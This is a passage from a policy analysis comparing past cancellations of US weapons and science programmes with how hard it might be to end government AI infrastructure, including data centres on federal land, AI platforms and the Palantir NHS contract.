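In 2009 Lockheed Martin's map of the F-22's supply chain showed about 1,040 firms in 44 states. *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report, cites the company's claim that the programme supported 25,000 direct jobs and 95,000 in all. Congress had already provided more than $62 billion, about 96% of the expected cost of 183 aircraft. Congress still stopped buying the F-22, so spreading the work was not enough to protect it.

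The jobs were less widely spread than the firms. Seven states had about three-quarters of the direct jobs, led by California with 6,532, and some states had fewer than 25.

### The F-22

The Air Force originally wanted 750 F-22s to fight Soviet aircraft. Later plans cut the number to 183, and George W. Bush's administration meant to stop there, but Congress paid for early parts for 20 more. In April 2009 Robert Gates, whom Barack Obama had kept on as defence secretary, announced that production would end at 187. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added $1.75 billion for seven more. On 21 July the full Senate voted 58–40 to remove the money, according to WBUR's *Senate Sides With Obama, Removes F-22 Money* (2009).

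*Washington Watch* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that support for the F-22 had been unexpectedly strong until Obama threatened a veto and the vice president and Gates lobbied in person. Saxby Chambliss, a senator from Georgia, where Lockheed had an F-22 plant, complained that in nearly 15 years in Congress he had never seen the White House lobby so hard. He was on the losing side, but the magazine's account matches his.

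The amendment also made senators choose between the F-22 and other spending. According to the debate in the Congressional Record (2009), the committee had paid for the seven aircraft by cutting other accounts. The amendment returned $850 million to operations and maintenance, $400 million to military personnel and $500 million to the defence budget generally. Senators who wanted more F-22s therefore had to vote against money for troops during two wars. Congress did not face this choice when it saved the E-7, because it could fund the alternatives as well.

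The Air Force was divided over stopping at 187 F-22s. Its secretary and chief of staff supported the decision, but the general in charge of Air Combat Command, which flies the fighters, wrote that 187 aircraft would put the national military strategy "at high risk". Chambliss pointed out that the officials who wanted to stop were political appointees, and that the chief of staff had put the military requirement at 243 but said the country couldn't afford it. During the V-22 dispute, the head of the Marines had told Congress that he would accept no other aircraft, but no service chief was willing to say that about the F-22.

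Chris Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney makes the F-22's engines, argued that the Senate was about to lay off at least 25,000 people to save two-tenths of 1% of the defence bill. Forty senators voted to keep the F-22 funding. Some of them probably agreed with the generals about the military risk, so the 40 votes don't measure the influence of jobs.

### The Crusader and Future Combat Systems

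The Crusader was a 40-ton tracked gun the Army had been developing since the late 1980s, at first to match Soviet artillery. *Crusader XM2001 Self-Propelled Howitzer* (Bruner and Bowman, 2002) put Army spending by 2002 at about $2 billion of an expected $11 billion or more. United Defense planned to assemble the gun in a new plant in Oklahoma, and its major subcontractors were in six other states. *Rumsfeld Decides to Kill Artillery System* (Los Angeles Times) reported that a White House lobbyist expected resistance beyond Oklahoma because firms in dozens of states would build parts. The Minneapolis Star Tribune counted more than 800 jobs at risk in Fridley, Minnesota, where engineers designed the gun, and 1,400 at subcontractors nationwide.

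Oklahoma's members of Congress included the assistant Republican leader in the Senate and the chairman of the House Republican conference. The Army also wanted the gun, which had done well in firing tests. The gun's supporters noted that most of the proposed alternatives were still in development.

Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary for the second time, moved quickly to end the Crusader gun programme. On 3 May 2002 his acquisition chief gave the Army until 10 June to compare the Crusader with its alternatives. On 8 May, before that deadline, Rumsfeld announced that he would end the programme. His deputy said Congress's timetable for the defence bill had forced the decision. On 13 May the acquisition chief banned the Army from spending any more on the gun. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma senator, told Rumsfeld that senior officers he had called had not known of the decision beforehand (Government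 Executive's *Rumsfeld defends decision to dump Crusader weapon* (2002)).

The House voted 359 to 58 for a defence bill that supported the Crusader gun, according to Government Executive's *Crusader becomes target in defense transition debate* (2002). Members were voting on the whole bill, so the margin doesn't measure support for the gun alone. The instruction to leave the gun alone was in the committee's report, which doesn't bind the Pentagon as a law does. The Senate committee wanted to stop the Pentagon spending Crusader money on other weapons until the Army had finished a study of alternatives. The White House threatened to veto any bill that limited the president's power to cancel the gun.

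In late June the House Appropriations Committee reluctantly accepted the cancellation and added $173 million to use the Crusader's technology in a lighter successor. The firms received formal notice of termination in August, and United Defense later won a contract for the successor, according to Army Technology. Estimates of the cost of ending the programme ranged from $136 million to $500 million, at most about 6% of the roughly $9 billion still to be spent.

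The Crusader was cancelled even though the Army wanted it and its substitutes weren't ready. The administration acted before the gun had a production line and gave the same firm other work, and its own party controlled the House.

The successor gun became part of Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan to replace much of its equipment with new vehicles, drones and sensors linked by one network. The Army expected the plan to cost about $160 billion and had spent around $18 billion on it by 2009. The plan had hundreds of suppliers in about 40 states. In April 2009 Gates proposed cancelling the vehicles, whose cost he put at $87 billion. He argued that their designers had not learned enough from the roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan.

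Gates announced the decision on the same day as his plans for the F-22 and several other programmes, before the White House had sent its budget to Congress. One of the other programmes was a fleet of presidential helicopters that was six years late and would cost $13 billion (PBS (2009)). Gates called the changes "interconnected" and asked people to judge them together (Gates (2009), *Budget Press Briefing*). Supporters of each programme then had to compete for attention with supporters of the others.

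Gates cancelled only part of Future Combat Systems. The Army kept developing some of the drones, sensors and network equipment for its existing brigades, and he promised a new vehicle programme, so contractors could compete for later work instead of fighting for the old contract. The Army cancelled the replacement vehicle too, in 2014, and its planned XM-30 is another attempt at the same job. The promise of a successor helped end an expensive programme, but it also committed the Army to more spending.

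### The collider and the space station

In June 1993 the House voted within two days on NASA's space station and the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The collider was expected to cost about $11 billion, and the government had already spent about $2 billion of that. Supporters of both projects pointed to contracts across the country.

| Date | Project | Votes to end it or cut its funds | Votes against |
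| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1989, House | Collider | 93 | 330 |
| 23 June 1993, House | Station | 215 | 216 |
| 24 June 1993, House | Collider | 280 | 150 |
| 28 June 1993, House | Station | 196 | 220 |
| 30 September 1993, Senate | Collider | 42 | 57 |
| 19 October 1993, House | Collider | 282 | 143 |
| 29 June 1994, House | Station | 155 | 278 |

In the first two 1993 votes, at least 65 House members voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider but did not vote to end the space station. The American Institute of Physics' *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) compares the two votes. The station's total comes from the Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives*, and the date of the collider vote from the institute's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). There are several competing explanations for the difference.

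Jim Slattery, the Kansas Democrat who proposed ending the collider, said the vote was "about money, and a lot of it", and cited a $300 billion deficit (AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993)). Legislators gave similar reasons for the station's narrow survival, along with the arrival of more than 100 new members, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The deficit explains why both projects were in trouble, but not why Congress cancelled only the collider, since the station was more expensive. The bill authorised another $12.7 billion for the station over seven years, while the collider needed about $9 billion.

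Another explanation is where the work was. The collider's tunnel was in Texas, while the station had three prime contractors and NASA centres in several states. Concentrating the work in Texas did not end the collider at once. Many states had hoped to win the project before the Energy Department picked Texas in November 1988, but seven months later the House still refused by 330 votes to 93 to cut its funds, as Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108* records. The location probably mattered more when the deficit became a bigger issue and the project's cost rose.

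President Clinton also worked harder for the station. He had ordered a smaller design, and NASA's administrator spent eight hours phoning members before the vote of 28 June, according to AIP. A contractor's spokesman gave the White House credit for the result (Los Angeles Times' *House Again OKs a Smaller Space Station*). But the station gained only four supporters between the two votes, while its opponents lost 19. Fifteen fewer members voted the second time, in an unusual Monday session, so absences may have affected the result as much as persuasion did.

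Foreign partners may also have helped the station. Europe, Japan and Canada were building parts of it, while the collider had attracted little foreign money. Russia didn't join the station until later in 1993, so its involvement can't explain that June's votes, but it may help to explain the station's comfortable win in 1994 (Los Angeles Times' *Funding for Space Station Survives House Vote* (1994)).

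Some members may also have voted to end the collider so that, a day after voting to keep the expensive station, they could tell voters they had saved money. The vote totals are consistent with this, but they would be the same if 65 members simply thought the station was worth more than the collider.

Since both projects had widely spread contracts, the spread can't explain why only one survived. The first vote on the station was so close that one member switching sides would have reversed it, so it is weak evidence for any explanation. The collider's defeat is more informative, because 65 of its opponents would have had to switch to save it.

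The collider also had more support in the Senate, which voted 57–42 to set aside an attempt to end it (Voteview, *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296*). The House then told its negotiators to insist on termination (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993), and the Senate gave way. Both chambers must agree on an appropriation, so one determined chamber can often end a project.

### The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract

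The nearest precedent for a large AI infrastructure contract is the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). The Pentagon planned to hire one firm to store and process its data, much of it classified, for up to ten years and $10 billion. Amazon and Microsoft were the finalists in July 2019, when President Trump said the administration would take "a very long look" at the contract. Rejected companies and some Republican lawmakers had complained to him about the process, while other lawmakers urged him not to delay the contract, according to *Lawmakers to Trump* (Superville and O'Brien, 2019).

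Oracle had sued over JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud computing contract, and been eliminated from the competition before Microsoft won it in October 2019. Amazon then sued, arguing that Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the decision. A judge stopped work in February 2020. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying its needs had changed. In December 2022 it awarded a replacement contract with a $9 billion ceiling to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

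JEDI was easy to cancel. The guaranteed minimum was only $1 million, and the judge had stopped work so early that no office depended on the system. Members of Congress had argued about who should win the contract, but they had no local workforce to defend when it ended.

Awarding all the work to one supplier gave its rivals a strong reason to attack the contract. Under the replacement, the same firms share the work, so the Pentagon can move tasks between them. But a future official who wanted to cancel the whole programme could face four large companies with a reason to keep it. Sharing a contract therefore probably makes the programme harder to end, even though each supplier is easier to drop.

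### Procedures that have overcome local resistance

#### Base closures

Military bases are the hardest test of local resistance, because closing one can take away a town's largest employer. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the effects before closing a large base, which gave local members time to organise. The Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade afterwards. Congress then created a special process, first in 1988 and in a fuller form in 1990:

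1. The defence secretary proposes a list of closures, using published criteria.
2. An independent commission reviews the list, holds hearings and can change it.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting the whole list, which the president can veto.

Five rounds of US military base closures between 1988 and 2005 shut more than 350 sites, large and small. Congress never blocked a list of proposed closures. In 2005 the House rejected an attempt to do so by 324 votes to 85.

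The base-closure process works partly because few members of Congress lose a large base in any one round. If a list closes large bases in 30 House districts, those 30 members can't trade votes to save individual bases, and the other 405 have little reason to reject the whole list. The 30 can still oppose the closures in public and blame the commission. Congress also approves the process before anyone knows which bases will be on the list.

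Grouping many items in one vote doesn't always help the side that wants cuts. When Clinton cancelled 38 military construction projects in 1997, Congress put them all in one bill and restored them by a large majority. The important difference is which side has to assemble a majority. Under the base-closure law, the cuts happen unless Congress acts, and members can't restore individual bases.

The process depends on Congress agreeing to limit its own power, and Congress has refused to authorise another round since 2005. That round cost about $35 billion to carry out, against a forecast of $21 billion, which gave opponents a good argument against holding another. A similar process for AI contracts would have the added problem that contracts are harder than bases to rank by common criteria.

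#### Replacement work

Gates presented the F-35 as new work for people who would lose jobs on the F-22. The Department of Defense's *Gates and Cartwright Q&A* (2009) contains his figures for direct jobs.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-22 | 24,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 |
| F-35 | 38,000 | 64,000 | 82,000 |

On these numbers, the F-35 would add four jobs for every job lost on the F-22. Gates told reporters that he had ignored politics in his decisions, but he had the job figures ready when they asked.

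The Air Force estimated that only about 110 of the F-22's roughly 1,000 first-tier suppliers also worked on the F-35, partly because foreign firms did so much of the F-35 work. Lockheed was the main contractor for both aircraft, and Pratt & Whitney made engines for both. The F-35 therefore gave the most influential firms less reason to fight the F-22's cancellation, but left about 900 smaller suppliers without replacement work. Those suppliers couldn't save the F-22, which fits the statistical evidence that small subcontracts win few votes.

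The new work also came late. Dodd warned that skilled workers would leave before the F-35 reached full-rate production, which had slipped to 2014. Carl Levin, who led the campaign to stop the F-22, answered with Pentagon plans to buy 70 F-35s in fiscal 2011, 109 in 2012 and 119 in 2013. The Pentagon bought about 95 over those years, roughly a third of the plan, and didn't approve full-rate production until 2024. Dodd was right about the delay, but his side had lost the vote long before this became clear. Officials who offer replacement work should check how many people the new programme has already hired, because such forecasts tend to be optimistic.

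#### Conditions on the money

In the fiscal 2009 budget, Congress provided $523 million for early parts for 20 more F-22s, but barred the Pentagon from committing more than $140 million of it until the new president certified that either continuing or ending production was in the national interest. Obama did not certify either. After the Senate vote, Congress took back $383 million, almost exactly the amount above the limit.

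The condition kept nearly three-quarters of the money unspent while a new administration decided whether to cancel the aircraft. Without it, the Pentagon might have signed contracts for the parts, and supporters could have argued that stopping would waste them. In November 2008 members of a House subcommittee pressed the Pentagon's acquisition chief to spend the money immediately, so they evidently understood that waiting would make the aircraft easier to cancel.

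Congress can also use conditions to protect a programme, as it did when it barred the Pentagon from ending the E-7 contract. It can cap a programme's total cost too, as it did with the F-22 from fiscal 1998. The F-22 programme ended more than $3 billion below its cap, so the cap probably didn't determine how many aircraft the Air Force got.

When Congress agreed to stop buying F-22s, it told the Air Force to plan how to preserve and store the special production tools. This made the decision easier to accept, because a later government could in principle restart the line, though none has.

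### How often federal programmes end

Famous cases give a poor idea of how often programmes end, because many cancellations attract little attention. In early 2002, for example, the Army itself was planning to cancel 18 smaller programmes, including an armoured earthmover and a bridge-laying vehicle, to free money for Future Combat Systems. A service can often end a small programme with little difficulty.

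*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) provides the best systematic evidence. It followed federal programmes after Congress created them and found that terminations and restructurings were common and that budgets changed substantially. Earlier scholars had tended to treat programmes as nearly permanent. The study covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

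Berry and his co-authors also found that a Congress is more likely to end or cut a programme when its party make-up differs greatly from that of the Congress that created it. One spike in terminations came in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

These findings cover domestic programmes, not weapons, so they don't show how likely Congress is to end a defence contract. Some domestic programmes are small grant schemes without a factory or a large contractor. The study is good evidence against the general belief that federal programmes last for ever, but weaker evidence about a platform such as Maven.

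Each of the five cancellations described here came less than two years after the presidency changed party: under Clinton for the collider, George W. Bush for the Crusader, Obama for the F-22 and Future Combat Systems, and Joe Biden for JEDI. New administrations have fewer past decisions to defend. A change of party makes an attempt at cancellation more likely but does not ensure that it succeeds. Carter moved against the B-1 in his first year, as Hegseth did against the E-7, and both aircraft came back.

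### The cases side by side

The White House threatened vetoes over the F-22 and the Crusader before Congress had decided their funding. The Pentagon withheld money for the V-22 after Congress had provided it, which GAO found unlawful. An official who wants to stop a programme is therefore in a much stronger position before the appropriations act than after it.

None of the five cancellations took away something people were using. The Air Force kept flying its 187 F-22s after production ended, and the other four programmes had not entered service. These cancellations are good precedents for stopping an AI system's expansion or cancelling a data centre before it opens, but weak ones for switching off a platform with 100,000 users.

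| Programme | Stage | Did its intended users want it? | Substitute | Presidential effort | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-22 | In production | Air Force leaders accepted the end, but the command that flew it wanted more | F-35, in early production | Veto threat and heavy lobbying against it | Production ended at 187 |
| Crusader | Development, with a working prototype | Yes | Guided weapons and a lighter gun, mostly in development | Veto threat against it | Ended in 2002, after about $2 billion |
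| Future Combat Systems | Development | Yes | Existing vehicles, and a promised new one | Obama backed Gates's package | Vehicles cancelled in 2009, after about $18 billion in all |
| Super Collider | Under construction | Particle physicists did, but other physicists disagreed | None | Clinton supported it, without much force | Ended in 1993, after about $2 billion |
| Space station | Design and development, after about $9 billion | Yes | A smaller version of the same station | Clinton redesigned it and lobbied for it | Survived by one vote in 1993 |
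| JEDI | Contract signed, but a court had stopped the work | Yes, until the Pentagon changed its plans | A contract shared by four firms | Trump questioned it; Biden's Pentagon ended it | Cancelled in 2021, with little spent |

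## Judging whether AI infrastructure gathers the same kind of support

When the Pentagon cancelled its JEDI cloud contract in 2021, no member of Congress had a local workforce to defend. AI purchases have grown since then, but little of the money goes to factories. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts 98% of federal AI spending in two business categories, information and professional and technical services. Manufacturers and other goods producers, by contrast, received 66% of the Pentagon subcontract money that Park and colleagues traced. The comparison is rough because the category describes the contract, so a cloud service counts as information even if the supplier built a data centre to provide it.

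The committees that would decide on AI infrastructure are the same ones that protect weapons programs. In IBM's count, the Defense Department holds 1,319 of the 1,743 federal AI contracts and 98.9% of their potential value, about $90.7 billion. Most of that amount is contract ceiling, the most the government could spend.

The three kinds of AI purchase differ from a weapons production line on most of the features that mattered in the earlier cases.

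| Feature | Weapons production line | Computing infrastructure | Software platform | Access to models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent jobs | About four job-years per $1 million of prime contract | Very few per dollar once builders leave | The supplier's engineers | Hardly any |
| Sites | A few large plants, with suppliers in dozens of states | One large site per project | The supplier's offices, with users everywhere | No clear place of work |
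| Local reliance | Strong in a few towns | Weak for jobs, possibly strong for tax income | None | None |
| Who in government wants it | Usually one military service | Bases that want backup power, and laboratories | Commands and their staff | Staff, who will often accept a rival |
| Substitutes | Often none ready | Other data centres, if the software can move | Years away | Months away |
| Local costs | Some noise and pollution | Electricity, water and land | None | None |

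### Jobs at a data centre

Private developers are building Project Jupiter, a data-centre complex in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It belongs to Stargate, the computing venture that President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, and the county agreed that year to issue up to $165 billion of bonds for the project. The developers promised about 2,500 construction jobs and 750 permanent full-time ones.

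If construction takes four years and the site then runs for 30, the promised jobs come to 32,500 job-years. At the full $165 billion, each job-year would cost about $5 million, or 20 times what Park and colleagues estimated for a prime defence contract. The bond figure is a ceiling, and the developers may spend much less, but even at a third of it, each job-year would cost more than six times the defence figure. Most of the money spent on a data centre buys chips, which other firms make elsewhere.

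Jobs per dollar may be the wrong measure of political protection, though, because a legislator who hears from 750 workers has little reason to care how much the chips cost. Congress twice overruled the Army to keep work at the tank plant in Lima, Ohio, which had slightly fewer workers than Project Jupiter would have.

Lima's workers had skills that few other local employers needed. Data-centre technicians and electricians who lose their jobs can probably move to another site more easily while the industry is growing this fast. A site in a remote county with no other data centre would be more like Lima.

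The construction jobs matter too, but only for a few years. An official who tries to stop a half-built data centre would face opposition from 2,500 workers and their unions. Once it opens, those workers have moved on to other projects.

### Sites on military and federal land

In November 2026 the Army invited companies to lease unused land on nine bases in nine states, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army prefers proposals that combine a power plant and a data centre. It will consider a power plant alone but not a data centre alone (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

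That preference explains who inside the government would want the project. Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026) describes the deal as land in exchange for energy resilience. The developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, 2026).

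Under such a lease, the Army would be a landlord and might never buy any computing from its tenant. Cancelling an AI contract would not close the site, and neither would cutting an appropriation, because private investors would pay for the building. The base would also depend on the tenant's power plant, whose costs the data centre's income would help to cover. A base commander could oppose closing a data centre that the Army doesn't use, for fear of losing the backup power. Someone judging such a lease should ask whether the power plant could keep running without the data centre, as well as checking the exit terms that any long computing lease needs.

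The offer is part of the Army's Strategic Capital Initiative, which began in February 2026 to bring private investment into defence infrastructure. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that by June a call for industry's ideas had drawn 200 proposals, and the Army was moving ahead with data centres among other projects.

The Energy Department made a similar offer in July 2025, when it chose four of its sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That November the president launched the Genesis Mission, directing the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research.

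These projects are the most likely of the government-linked ones to gather the kind of support that weapons programs have. The towns around the four sites have depended on federal nuclear work for decades, and their members of Congress already defend it. The department's laboratories also want the computing, much as the Marines wanted the V-22. Scientists' support doesn't guarantee that a project will survive, though. Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though particle physicists wanted it.

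### Who bears the local costs

Large data centres often meet local opposition, while subcontracts for aircraft parts rarely do. In a University of Pennsylvania poll from August 2026, which Cook cites, roughly three in five US adults opposed new data centres in their area, up sharply in about four months. People under 30 were the most opposed, and analysts reported hostility in both parties.

The region around El Paso, Texas, shows what people object to.

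- **Electricity and emissions.** Three new data centres near the Texas–New Mexico border will emit millions of tons of greenhouse gases once complete, according to Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*. Neither place had allowed for them in its climate plan. New Mexico can regulate air quality and noise on its own side but has no power over a site a few hundred yards away in Texas.
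- **Water.** Project Jupiter's developers say that the desert county has plenty of water for the complex, and some residents doubt it (Burnett (2026), in *Worries over water*).
- **Land.** El Paso residents, among them engineers, teachers and high-school students, have asked the city to regulate future large data centres more strictly, citing land use as well as energy and water, in KTEP's *El Paso Residents Voice Concerns Over Rapid Rise of Data Centers* (2026).

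Military sites meet the same resistance. A possible data centre near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska would cover a recreation area that local families use. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) describes local leaders torn between their neighbours' worries and their community's traditional support for the military, who may have no power to stop a project. A group called Veterans for Public Lands asked for a pause on data centres on public land shortly before the Army published its offer.

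Supporters of the projects can invoke national security, which local critics find hard to counter. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, an article in the left-wing magazine *In These Times* about a project at Fort Bliss, outside El Paso, argues that the administration and technology firms use "national security" to override opposition. The magazine is hostile to the projects, but the law supports part of its point, because county zoning boards generally have no authority over federal land.

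### Whether spreading the sites wins or loses support

A weapons contractor that adds a supplier in another district may gain the support of that district's representative and risks almost nothing. A data centre brings a district some jobs and tax income, but it also places demands on the grid and the water supply, so the representative may oppose it. Spreading data centres over many districts therefore probably loses support before they are built.

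The balance may change once a data centre is running. By then the land has been built on and the loudest fight is over, but the payments to local government continue. Project Jupiter's developers promised Doña Ana County about $360 million over 30 years, or $12 million a year. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. A county that has hired teachers with that income would lose them if the site closed. Thorpe's idea of economic reliance covers work, but a county can depend on tax income in the same way.

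Local opposition is therefore a poor predictor of how easily the government could close a site later. It is evidence that stopping a data centre before it opens may be popular, but it is little help in predicting support for closing one in the tenth year of a lease. Anyone assessing a site on federal land should also find out how much the county can tax it, since a county that collects little tax from the site would lose little if it closed.

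Europe offers a different test of spreading. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" (very large computing centres) for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. That is a little over €4 billion each, and private investors are meant to supply much of the money.

Seven host countries could matter far more in the Council of the EU, where 27 governments vote, than seven host districts would in the US House, which has 435. Most Council decisions need the support of at least 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the population. If the seven hosts included several of the largest countries, they could block a law that closed the programme. They could not pass new funding for it on their own, because that also needs a majority. Governments that wanted a site and didn't get one would have less reason to pay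 for a second round, just as states that lost the Super Collider to Texas had less reason to fund it.

### Who defends a platform or a model

A software platform has no equivalent of Lima, but its users form a large group of supporters, the largest it has. The Maven Smart System has more than 100,000 users, and military commands that rely on it can complain to Congress much as the Marines did. Users are spread so widely that hardly any district depends on them, so they exert influence through the chain of command and committee hearings.

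The firms that install and adapt a platform also gain from keeping it. In Britain, Palantir leads a consortium that includes the consultancies Accenture and PwC, which would lose work if its health contract ended. American contractors that build Palantir's software into their own products, as the Army wants them to, would have a reason to resist replacing it.

A large computing supplier can make itself hard to replace without any such allies, because a customer can switch data centres only if its software can run in the new one. The Navy, for example, has a cloud system that it can't move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it (Toh and Mullins).

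Among the parts of AI infrastructure, models have the weakest group of defenders. Staff complained when the Pentagon removed Claude, but many later accepted ChatGPT. That left Anthropic's investors and lobbyists to defend the company.

Those lobbying operations have grown fast, but their budgets are still modest beside the industry's campaign money. In 2025, the last full year of disclosure filings, Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million that year. That is about eight times what the whole weapons industry gave House members in the 2020 election cycle, although the fund can also spend on Senate and state races.

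Large political donations don't necessarily protect contracts. Weapons firms direct theirs to the people who decide their funding. Toh and Gledhill note that the defence industry gave some of its largest contributions in the 2024 cycle to the leaders of the two armed services committees. The new AI donations are mainly about regulation, on which the firms disagree. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports stronger AI rules, which Leading the Future opposes. The industry would probably unite against a general cut in government AI spending. But if the government dropped one firm's model, its rivals would have reason to welcome it, since they would compete for the work.

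### Britain's AI suppliers

Britain is a useful second case because it has no equivalent of the congressional district that wins a production line. The government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, and committees of MPs can criticise a contract but can't remove its funding.

Piggott (2026), in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, counts 2,224 public AI contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and 12 October 2026. More than £1.5 billion of that came in 2026, a record. Piggott's firm, Tussell, finds the contracts by searching for AI keywords, so the total depends on how buyers describe their purchases.

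| Supplier | AI contracts since 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft | £1.03 billion |
| Palantir | £670 million |
| KPMG | £320 million |
| Hochtief | £300 million |

Microsoft and Palantir together hold about a third of the total. Nearly all of Microsoft's share is one £1 billion contract from 2021 for the Met Office's weather supercomputer, without which Microsoft would probably drop out of the top ten. Palantir's share comes from several departments and is growing. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) used earlier figures, in which Microsoft's total was nearly three times Palantir's, but it is now about one and a half times as large.

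Part of the growth came without competitive tendering. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £240.6 million direct award to Palantir, covering April 2026 to March 2029, according to Stotles' *What Palantir reveals about supplier footprint in UK government*.

British public technology has long had a problem with supplier concentration. Computer Weekly's *Public sector spends £16.6bn directly with tech suppliers every year* reports that large suppliers received 84% of the £16.6 billion that public bodies spent directly with technology firms in 2023/24. When HMRC, the tax office, bought ten years of cloud services in March 2026, Amazon was the only bidder for the £472 million contract. MPs cite that contract as their main example of a failing market, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*.

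Local councils have even less choice. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 17 officials, practitioners and specialists in mid-2025 about AI in public services, using provision for children with special educational needs as their case. One participant said that councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors", which may not act promptly on requests for changes. Another said that there were very few specialist firms, and that they add their own AI to products councils already use and then charge for it. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but they weaken the claim that AI suppliers are interchangeable. That claim may hold for the leading models but not for the specialised products that run a council's services.

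American suppliers have begun to face political opposition. In May 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told ministers to put more emphasis on British firms in sectors such as AI. The same month London's City Hall objected to a contract for Palantir to analyse data for criminal investigations, over doubts about how the buyers had tested the market (Think Digital Partners' *UK digital procurement roundup* (2026)). By October, UK-based firms had won just under £2.2 billion of AI contracts since 2018, against £2.28 billion for US firms, which had led by almost £1 billion a few months earlier. A preference for domestic suppliers makes a foreign firm easier to drop, but it may give the British replacement the kind of protection the foreign firm lacked.

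### The NHS and Palantir

In November 2023 NHS England, which runs England's health service, chose the Palantir consortium to build the Federated Data Platform, which links data across hospitals. The deal is worth up to £330 million over seven years, but the government committed to only three. According to NHS England's *Contract explainer*, it could then extend the contract by two years, and after that twice by one year. The first decision on an extension was due in early 2027.

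The campaign to end Palantir's NHS contract had an unusually good opportunity, because a contract break was approaching, doctors and campaign groups opposed the firm, and there was little evidence of benefit. In an April debate, Martin Wrigley MP said that about half of some 200 hospital trusts were live on the platform and only a quarter of those reported benefits (Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform Debate* (2026)). In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to use the break and publish a costed exit plan by the end of the year (*Rewiring the state* (2026)). In July the health committee asked ministers to find an alternative by spring, according to Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*.

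Ministers extended Palantir's NHS contract to 2029 anyway. The health minister, James Frith, told MPs on 16 November 2026 that the search for its successor would start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Campaigners disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project celebrated the March 2029 end date in *WIN* (2026). Foxglove, another campaign group, saw signs of the lock-in it had warned about, and reported that Palantir's chief lobbyist had emailed MPs about using the extra time to improve the firm's position for future contracts (Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

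The reported reason for the extension was that a government review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, called this "nonsense", because the firm must support the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. The review could be right that four months was too short to build a replacement, and Hegarty could be right that one wasn't needed that soon.

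If ministers had ended the contract in March 2027 and used all 24 months of support, Palantir would have stayed until March 2029, the same date as under the extension. The NHS would have spent those two years moving off the platform, whereas under the extension the government expects every NHS provider to join it and start using its main products by 2028/29 (Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026)). The platform will therefore have the most users in the year when ministers say they will replace its supplier.

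The timetable is also tight. An 18-month search would have to begin by the end of September 2027 to choose a supplier before the contract expires, and even that would leave no time to move data. An independent review led by Imperial College London is due to deliver its final report in 2029, too late to guide the choice. Unless officials start earlier, they will probably need either the 24 months of support or one of the remaining one-year extensions.

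Tom Bartlett, who led the 150-person team that built the platform, thinks the NHS has no practical way to change supplier unless it goes backwards and waits, perhaps for ten years, for a rival to emerge. He is obviously attached to the product, and ministers have now staked their credibility on finding a rival much sooner. But ministers still judged that they couldn't leave at the first opportunity, even though NHS England had cited short commitments, data export and in-house skills as protections against lock-in.

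No MP had a factory to defend, and two committees of MPs wanted the contract to end. The platform survived its first break point only because of switching costs and ministerial caution. Because of the opposition, the government now has a public end date that it would find embarrassing to abandon.

### Harder to stop than weapons, or easier?

People who expect AI spending to be harder to stop than weapons spending make two arguments. The first is that AI is general-purpose. A bomber does one job for one service, so cancelling it takes one political fight, while an AI platform has users in logistics, finance, recruiting and targeting, each with their own reason to keep it. The second is that the United States needs data centres to keep up with China, an argument any legislator can use, whether or not their district has a site. Fordham's point about trade and the navy applies here, since a stake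 in a policy's aim can matter as much as income from it.

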